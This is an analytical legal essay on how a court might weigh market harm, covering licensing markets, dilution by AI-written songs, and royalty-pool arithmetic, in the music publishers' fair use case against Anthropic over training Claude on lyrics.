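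In his 2025 summary judgment ruling in *Ross*, Judge Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, but he had already decided that Ross's use wasn't transformative.

The music groups say the objection applies only to theoretical markets. They rely on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the oil company's scientists photocopied journal articles for their own files. The Second Circuit counted the lost license fees because publishers had begun selling permission to photocopy. To avoid circular reasoning, it limited the rule to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The groups argue that training licenses meet that standard because companies are buying them. They say *Tresóna* is different because there was no market for the choir's use.

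This is a reasonable limit on what owners can claim, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A newspaper might well pay the $200 to avoid an argument, and if a hundred newspapers did, there would be a real market in permissions for reviews, yet the reviews would still be fair use. The Second Circuit recognized this problem in *Bill Graham Archives*, the case about Grateful Dead posters. The owner argued that it licensed its images to others, and the court answered that losing fees in a transformative market isn't the kind of harm that counts. The music groups wrongly describe the case as one in which the owner failed to show a market.

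The cases are consistent if the first factor largely determines whether license fees matter. The owners could count lost fees against Texaco's photocopies and Zillow's use of the photographs, which weren't transformative enough to be fair, but not against the choir or the Grateful Dead book, because their purposes were transformative. If Lee follows this pattern, the publishers' licensing deals will help them mainly after she has rejected Anthropic's account of its purpose, when they need the help least.

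Lee could also take a position between these. *Warhol* treats the difference in purpose as a matter of degree, so she could find training only somewhat transformative and give lost license fees some weight. Or she could count fees for outputs that reproduce lyrics but not fees for training. Publishers already sell licenses to display lyrics, so the argument that Claude might replace a licensed display doesn't depend on any assumption about training.

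### The Copyright Office's view

The music groups' best support on training licenses comes from the pre-publication version of the US Copyright Office's report on generative AI training, released in May 2025. The Office wrote that a licensing market doesn't have to be long-standing or complete to count. According to the groups' brief, the Office also concluded that markets for training licenses existed or were likely to develop for some kinds of work, particularly music.

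The brief then overstates the Office's certainty. It quotes the Office as recognizing that licensing markets "are available to meet AI training needs", so that unlicensed use is disfavored under the fourth factor. The Office said only that unlicensed use would be disfavored *where* such markets are available, and that fair use might gain support where the obstacles to licensing were insurmountable.

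Music probably meets the condition better than most writing does. A few companies control a large share of popular songs and already license huge catalogs to Spotify, Apple and Amazon. Anthropic told the Copyright Office in 2023 that a rule always requiring licenses would "effectively lock up access to the vast majority of works". That concern is serious for old blogs and forum posts whose owners nobody can find, but much less so for Universal's songs. The music groups reply that the difficulty of licensing some works doesn't mean Anthropic should get all works for free.

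This dispute over practicality is separate from the circularity objection. If training on lyrics is fair use, Anthropic doesn't need a license, however easy it is to get one. Lee also doesn't have to follow the Office's report. The two judges in her district effectively declined to follow it when they rejected lost training fees a month later.

### What Lee said about licensing in 2025

In her March 2025 order, Lee called the claimed harm to the training market speculative. She wrote that the publishers were "essentially asking the Court to define" a market while fair use remained unsettled. Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all* quotes part of this passage.

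The publishers can now answer her first concern better, because every music deal in the table came after that ruling and the deals involve all three major music groups. The injunction also required them to show irreparable harm, which is a harder test for them than the fourth factor. Money can almost by definition repair the loss of a license fee, so that loss was poor support for an injunction, but it could still count as market harm.

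Her second concern resembles the circularity objection, and the new deals don't resolve it. Udio and Klay Vision may have paid because they needed permission, or because they wanted good recordings, record companies' cooperation and no risk of lawsuits. Their licenses show that training rights can be sold, but Lee still has to decide whether Anthropic was required to pay for them.

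## New AI-written lyrics as competition

The publishers' remaining claim of market harm is that new AI-written songs dilute the market for theirs without copying anything from them. Listeners who spend an evening with AI-written ballads hear fewer ballads by people, and a film producer who wants a song about heartbreak has more to choose from and can offer less. Unlike the claims about lyric sites and licenses, this one doesn't depend on Claude repeating anyone's words or on Anthropic owing a fee for training, so it could apply to every song the publishers own.

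According to Complete Music Update, the publishers told Judge Lee that "this market harm is not hypothetical" and that people use Claude to produce lyrics "in huge numbers". In the Concord Music Group motion, they say the resulting songs divert streaming royalties from existing songs, crowd out emerging songwriters and discourage others from starting. The lost royalties concern the publishers' own catalog, but the harm to newcomers mostly concerns songs not yet written, which Anthropic can't have copied.

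### The Copyright Office and *Kadrey*

The US Copyright Office set out the theory in May 2025, in the same pre-publication report that discusses training licenses. It warned that the speed and scale of AI "pose a serious risk of diluting markets" for the kinds of works a model trained on. Authors would face more competition for sales, and audiences would have more trouble finding their work. The Office admitted that this was uncharted territory. It relied on section 107, in which Congress told courts to consider the "effect" of a use on the market without limiting them to one kind.

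Judge Chhabria endorsed the theory a month later in *Kadrey*. He reasoned that an AI-written romance novel replaces a human-written one when someone buys it instead, even if the two share no sentences. He predicted that dilution "will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor", and therefore the fair use dispute.

Meta won anyway, because the authors suing it had offered almost no evidence of dilution. The *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026), filed by three tech industry groups that support Anthropic, therefore dismisses this part of *Kadrey* as an advisory opinion on a question the parties had hardly briefed. The groups are right that it didn't decide the case, but Lee can still adopt the reasoning if she finds it convincing.

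Chhabria doubted that dilution from AI-written books would take many sales from famous authors, whose readers want books by them in particular, but he thought it might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. This reasoning is awkward for the publishers, who are suing over songs by some of the most famous acts in pop. A fan looking for a particular Beach Boys song won't accept a new song about surfing instead. Famous songs are easier to replace on a background playlist, where the listener may not care who wrote the next track.

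Both sides can also cite the wording of the fourth factor. The Copyright Office noted that "effect" is broad, but Congress asked about the effect on the market for "the copyrighted work", which suggests a particular song and not songs in general. Complete Music Update describes Chhabria as willing to consider harm to a category of works, which in this case would be lyrics. Lee would have to decide whether the statute lets her consider harm that broadly.

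### *Bartz* and the Ninth Circuit

Judge Alsup had rejected the theory two days before Chhabria endorsed it. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* feared an explosion of competing works, and Alsup said this was no different from complaining about training schoolchildren to write well. In his view, copyright exists to advance original works, "not to protect authors against competition". The law firm Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* describes the two judges as reaching opposite conclusions and *Kadrey* as a roadmap for other authors. The music publishers have followed that roadmap closely.

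Chhabria objected to the comparison mainly because of scale, which doesn't fully answer Alsup. If the law ignores competition from one lawful new song, it isn't obvious why it should count competition from a million. Chhabria's best answer is that courts never had to consider this kind of harm before because no earlier copier could have caused much of it.

Neither opinion binds Lee, but *Sega v. Accolade* does, and it favors Anthropic. The Ninth Circuit distinguished copying that takes over the demand for the original from copying that "simply enables the copier to enter the market for works of the same type". Accolade's football game might have reduced sales of Sega's, but the court thought a sports fan could easily buy both. In *Connectix*, the court added that copyright gave Sony no monopoly over the market for devices that play its games.

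The publishers can distinguish these cases. Accolade was one company selling a handful of games, and it wanted only the functional parts of Sega's code. A fan who buys two football games pays both companies in full, whereas streaming services divide a limited amount of money among all the songs that people play. These are real differences, but the publishers have no appeals court decision in which competition from works that copy nothing counted against fair use, and the court in *Sega* came close to saying that such competition doesn't matter.

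### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

EFF argues that only harm from the use of protected expression counts under the fourth factor. It relies on the Google Books case, where the Second Circuit imagined a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio, finds it in a snippet of a biography, and no longer needs the book. The biographer loses a sale, but nobody owns the date, so the court didn't treat the loss as copyright harm. EFF says the same is true when a new song satisfies someone's taste for a style, because nobody owns a style either.

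The publishers answer that Anthropic did copy protected expression when it copied whole lyrics to train Claude, and that the new songs result from that copying. The two sides therefore disagree about how the copying has to cause the harm. EFF thinks the public has to receive some of the protected words in place of the original. The publishers argue it is enough that Anthropic used those words to build a competitor.

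EFF's rule fits the older cases better. EFF also cites *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures* (2026), in which the Ninth Circuit looked for "substantial amounts of the original expression", but that case gives the rule less support. It concerned whether the film *Top Gun: Maverick* infringed a magazine article. Anthropic's training copies contain all of the original expression, so *Yonay* doesn't help decide which consequences of making them should count.

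EFF also says that songs by Claude's users are irrelevant because the analysis covers only Anthropic's training, not third parties' later uses. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of its brief, where EFF, like the tech groups, points to creative work by people who use AI as a reason to find training fair. If users' songs count as a public benefit of training, a judge can reasonably ask whether they also cause harm. She might still decide that this harm comes from competition the law encourages, as when a good new songwriter takes listeners from an old one.

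Finally, EFF wants Congress to decide whether a new technology requires a new rule. It notes that portrait painters once feared the camera but later earned money by selling photographic reproductions of their paintings. That history doesn't establish that songwriters will fare as well. Lee also wouldn't necessarily be making a new rule if she agreed with the Copyright Office that Congress already chose a word broad enough to cover dilution.

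According to PayAuthors, the publishers focused on evidence in their August brief. They distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* partly because the authors in those cases hadn't proved market harm, and pointed to AI songs crowding streaming platforms and charts. That addresses Chhabria's demand for proof, but not the objections of EFF and Alsup, who would reject the theory regardless of the proof.

### The free speech argument

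Anthropic's supporters also say that the dilution theory threatens free speech. The tech groups cite *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), in which the Supreme Court said that copyright law needs no separate First Amendment review unless Congress has changed the law's "traditional contours". They argue that counting lawful new songs as harm would be such a change.

In the *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors*, Edward Lee and Rebecca Tushnet go further and say that dilution would discriminate against people because they used AI. They give the example of Chief Justice John Roberts's son, who used AI to create a song. They also note that the Constitution lets Congress protect authors' "respective writings", which doesn't include whole genres.

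But a ruling against Anthropic wouldn't make anyone's song illegal, and the Chief Justice's son would owe the publishers nothing. The publishers want Judge Lee to consider the competition when she decides whether Anthropic could copy their lyrics for free, and they don't claim to own country music. The constitutional argument is stronger if a ruling made developers withdraw their models or block them from writing songs, since people would lose a way of writing lawful lyrics. Lee may not need to decide the constitutional question, because judges usually interpret a statute to avoid one when they can.

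### From a request to a song

Even if Lee accepts the theory, the publishers still have to connect Claude to the competition. Their best-known figure, which EconoTimes reported, is Oppenheim's count of nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months, or about 660 a day.

Lee asked how Claude's lyric writing threatens demand for the publishers' songs. Most of the requests for lyrics probably never led to a released song. Many people probably want a verse for a birthday card or a joke about a colleague and never intend to record anything. Others may ask for the same song ten times while they revise it.

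Universal gives a figure of 60,000 AI uploads a day, or about 22 million a year. Even if every request to Claude had led to a released song, those songs would have made up only about 1 percent of the uploads. The real share at that rate of requests must be much lower.

However, the comparison could understate Claude's role. Oppenheim's count may come from the six months of records that the court ordered Anthropic to sample, which cover periods before and after the publishers sued in October 2023. Far more people use Claude now, so the current number of requests could be many times higher. Most counts of AI tracks also wouldn't include songs with Claude's lyrics that a band performs on real instruments.

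The publishers have at least one example of a song made with Claude that people heard. The tech groups say the motion cites a popular one with tens of thousands of views on YouTube. This shows that someone can turn Claude's lyrics into a song with an audience, but not how often it happens, and tens of thousands of views is a small audience for a business that depends on hits.

The publishers' claim about AI songs on streaming services and the charts is broader, because it covers songs "created with tools like Claude", as Complete Music Update reports. A chart position shows that people are listening to an AI song, but its lyrics could have come from ChatGPT, a music generator such as Suno, or a person. The publishers would need evidence of where the lyrics came from before they could count the song as competition from Claude.

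The publishers also quote interviews that Anthropic conducted with people in creative jobs, using Claude as the interviewer. Some interviewees feared "streaming platform saturation" or that AI would automate music until "the artistic economy collapses". The quotations are embarrassing for Anthropic because they come from its own interviews with people who used its product. But they are opinions about what may happen, and don't show that any musician has lost royalties.

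The listening figures are less alarming than the upload figures, since Universal's Michael Nash put AI tracks at less than half of 1 percent of genuine listening. That share may grow, and the fourth fair use factor also covers potential harm.

The expert analysis that Anthropic cites, about public interest in online lyrics, doesn't measure competition from new AI-written lyrics. A more useful study would search released songs for lyrics that Claude wrote for users, then add up the streams of any matches. It would miss songs whose writers had heavily changed Claude's words, but it would count how often people played the songs instead of counting requests.

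### How a royalty pool spreads the loss

According to the Concord Music Group motion, services such as Spotify pay rightsholders from a fixed pool, in proportion to each one's share of the platform's streams.

Suppose the pool is $100 million and people play 10 billion streams. A publisher with 2 billion of them gets a fifth of the money, or $20 million. Now suppose people also play 500 million streams of songs with AI-written lyrics. The publisher still has 2 billion streams, but out of 10.5 billion, so it gets about $19.05 million, a loss of about $950,000.

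If Claude wrote the lyrics for 5 million of the added streams, or 1 percent, those streams would cost the publisher about $10,000. The table also shows what happens if AI songs make up 0.5 percent of listening, the upper limit Nash gave investors.

| Added streams | Number | Publisher's income | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $20 million | $0 |
| All songs with AI-written lyrics | 500 million | $19.05 million | $950,000 |
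| Claude's 1 percent of those | 5 million | $19.99 million | $10,000 |
| All AI songs, at Nash's ceiling | 50 million | $19.9 million | $100,000 |
| Claude's 1 percent, at Nash's ceiling | 500,000 | $19.999 million | $1,000 |

The amounts are invented, but they show that the size of the loss depends heavily on whose conduct Lee considers. If she counts only Claude, the publisher loses $1 in every $2,000, which hardly any judge would call serious. If she applies the widespread-conduct test and counts every developer that trained the same way, the loss is nearly a hundred times larger, but still under 5 percent of the publisher's income, or half of 1 percent at Nash's ceiling. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court asked whether widespread copying would have a "substantially adverse impact" on the potential market, so Lee would have to decide whether losses of that size are substantial or likely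 to become so.

She would also have to decide which companies are doing the same thing as Anthropic. Most entirely AI-made tracks need a program that generates sound, and people may play them for the melody or the voice. Training such a program on recordings may be different from training a chatbot on web text. If Lee left out the music generators, the example's count of 500 million streams could fall a great deal.

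A real pool isn't completely fixed, because a streaming service that gains subscribers has more money to share. In the example, the publisher would lose nothing if the extra listening raised the pool to $105 million. Contracts like Universal's, which exclude purely AI-generated tracks, can also reduce such losses, although they might not exclude a human performance of Claude's lyrics.

The arithmetic would also be the same without AI. If a popular new singer released an album that people played 500 million times, the publisher would lose the same $950,000, and nobody would think it had a legal complaint. The example shows how competition reduces a publisher's share, but it can't show that the competition is unfair. To prove unfairness, the publishers need to trace the AI songs back to Anthropic's copying.

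### What Claude could write without these lyrics

The tech groups give the example of a children's book about a trip to the zoo that no developer used for training. A model could still help people write other books about zoos, and the author would face the same competition as authors whose books the developer had copied. The groups conclude that a theory of harm must be wrong if it applies equally to both.

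Only an author whose work someone copied can sue for infringement, so the zoo book's author would have no case however large the loss. But if that author suffers as much as those whose books the developer copied, the copying of any one book probably didn't cause the harm.

The fourth factor concerns the effect "of the use", so Lee should compare the actual market with the market as it would have been without the copying. The result of that comparison depends on what she assumes Anthropic would have left out of the training data.

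If Anthropic had left only the 499 songs in the suit out of Claude's training data, Claude would almost certainly write lyrics just as well. Those songs were a tiny part of the data, and Claude could learn about rhyme and choruses from many others. The publisher in the example would still lose about $10,000 to songs with Claude's lyrics, so the copying at issue causes practically none of that loss.

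If Anthropic had instead left out every lyric still under copyright, Claude could have learned from hymns, folk songs and hits from before 1931, as well as from poems and articles about songwriting. It might then write a decent country ballad, but it would probably be much worse at rap, because no rap lyrics are old enough to be out of copyright. Copying protected lyrics could therefore have caused much of the competition in rap and little of it in older styles.

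Anthropic could also have left out all the copyrighted text it had no license to use. PayAuthors reports that, according to Anthropic, a general model needs essentially all the text on the public web, so without that text Claude might not exist. The whole $10,000 loss would then be a result of copying. But most of the copied text would be other people's articles, recipes and forum posts, and the publishers can't claim harm from the use of works they don't own.

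The widespread-conduct test doesn't solve this problem for the publishers. If a hundred developers each copied the 499 songs, with almost no effect on any of their models, the combined effect would still be very small. The test helps the publishers much more if Lee treats the conduct as training on all copyrighted lyrics without permission. That seems a fair description of what Anthropic did, since it didn't choose these songs over others. It would also match Anthropic's approach to the third factor, where the company wants her to consider the training data as a whole.

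Some AI songs would compete with human ones even if every developer paid for licenses. Udio and Suno have agreed to licenses with major music companies, and a licensed model can write a new song as easily as an unlicensed one. Publishers would still be better off with licensing, because they would receive fees and could negotiate limits, such as keeping the new songs off streaming services. The harm from unlicensed training is therefore only the difference between AI competition with licenses and without them, not the whole effect of AI on songwriters.

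Training otherwise identical models with and without lyrics would show whether lyrics help Claude with other tasks, and the same models could be used to test how training on lyrics affects competition. Musicians could compare lyrics from the two models without knowing which model wrote them, and choose the ones they would record. If they chose equally from both, Anthropic could say that AI lyrics would compete with the publishers' songs whether or not it had copied any. If they strongly preferred the model trained on lyrics, the publishers would have evidence that the copying produced a better competitor, though Alsup and EFF would still say that copyright law allows that competition.
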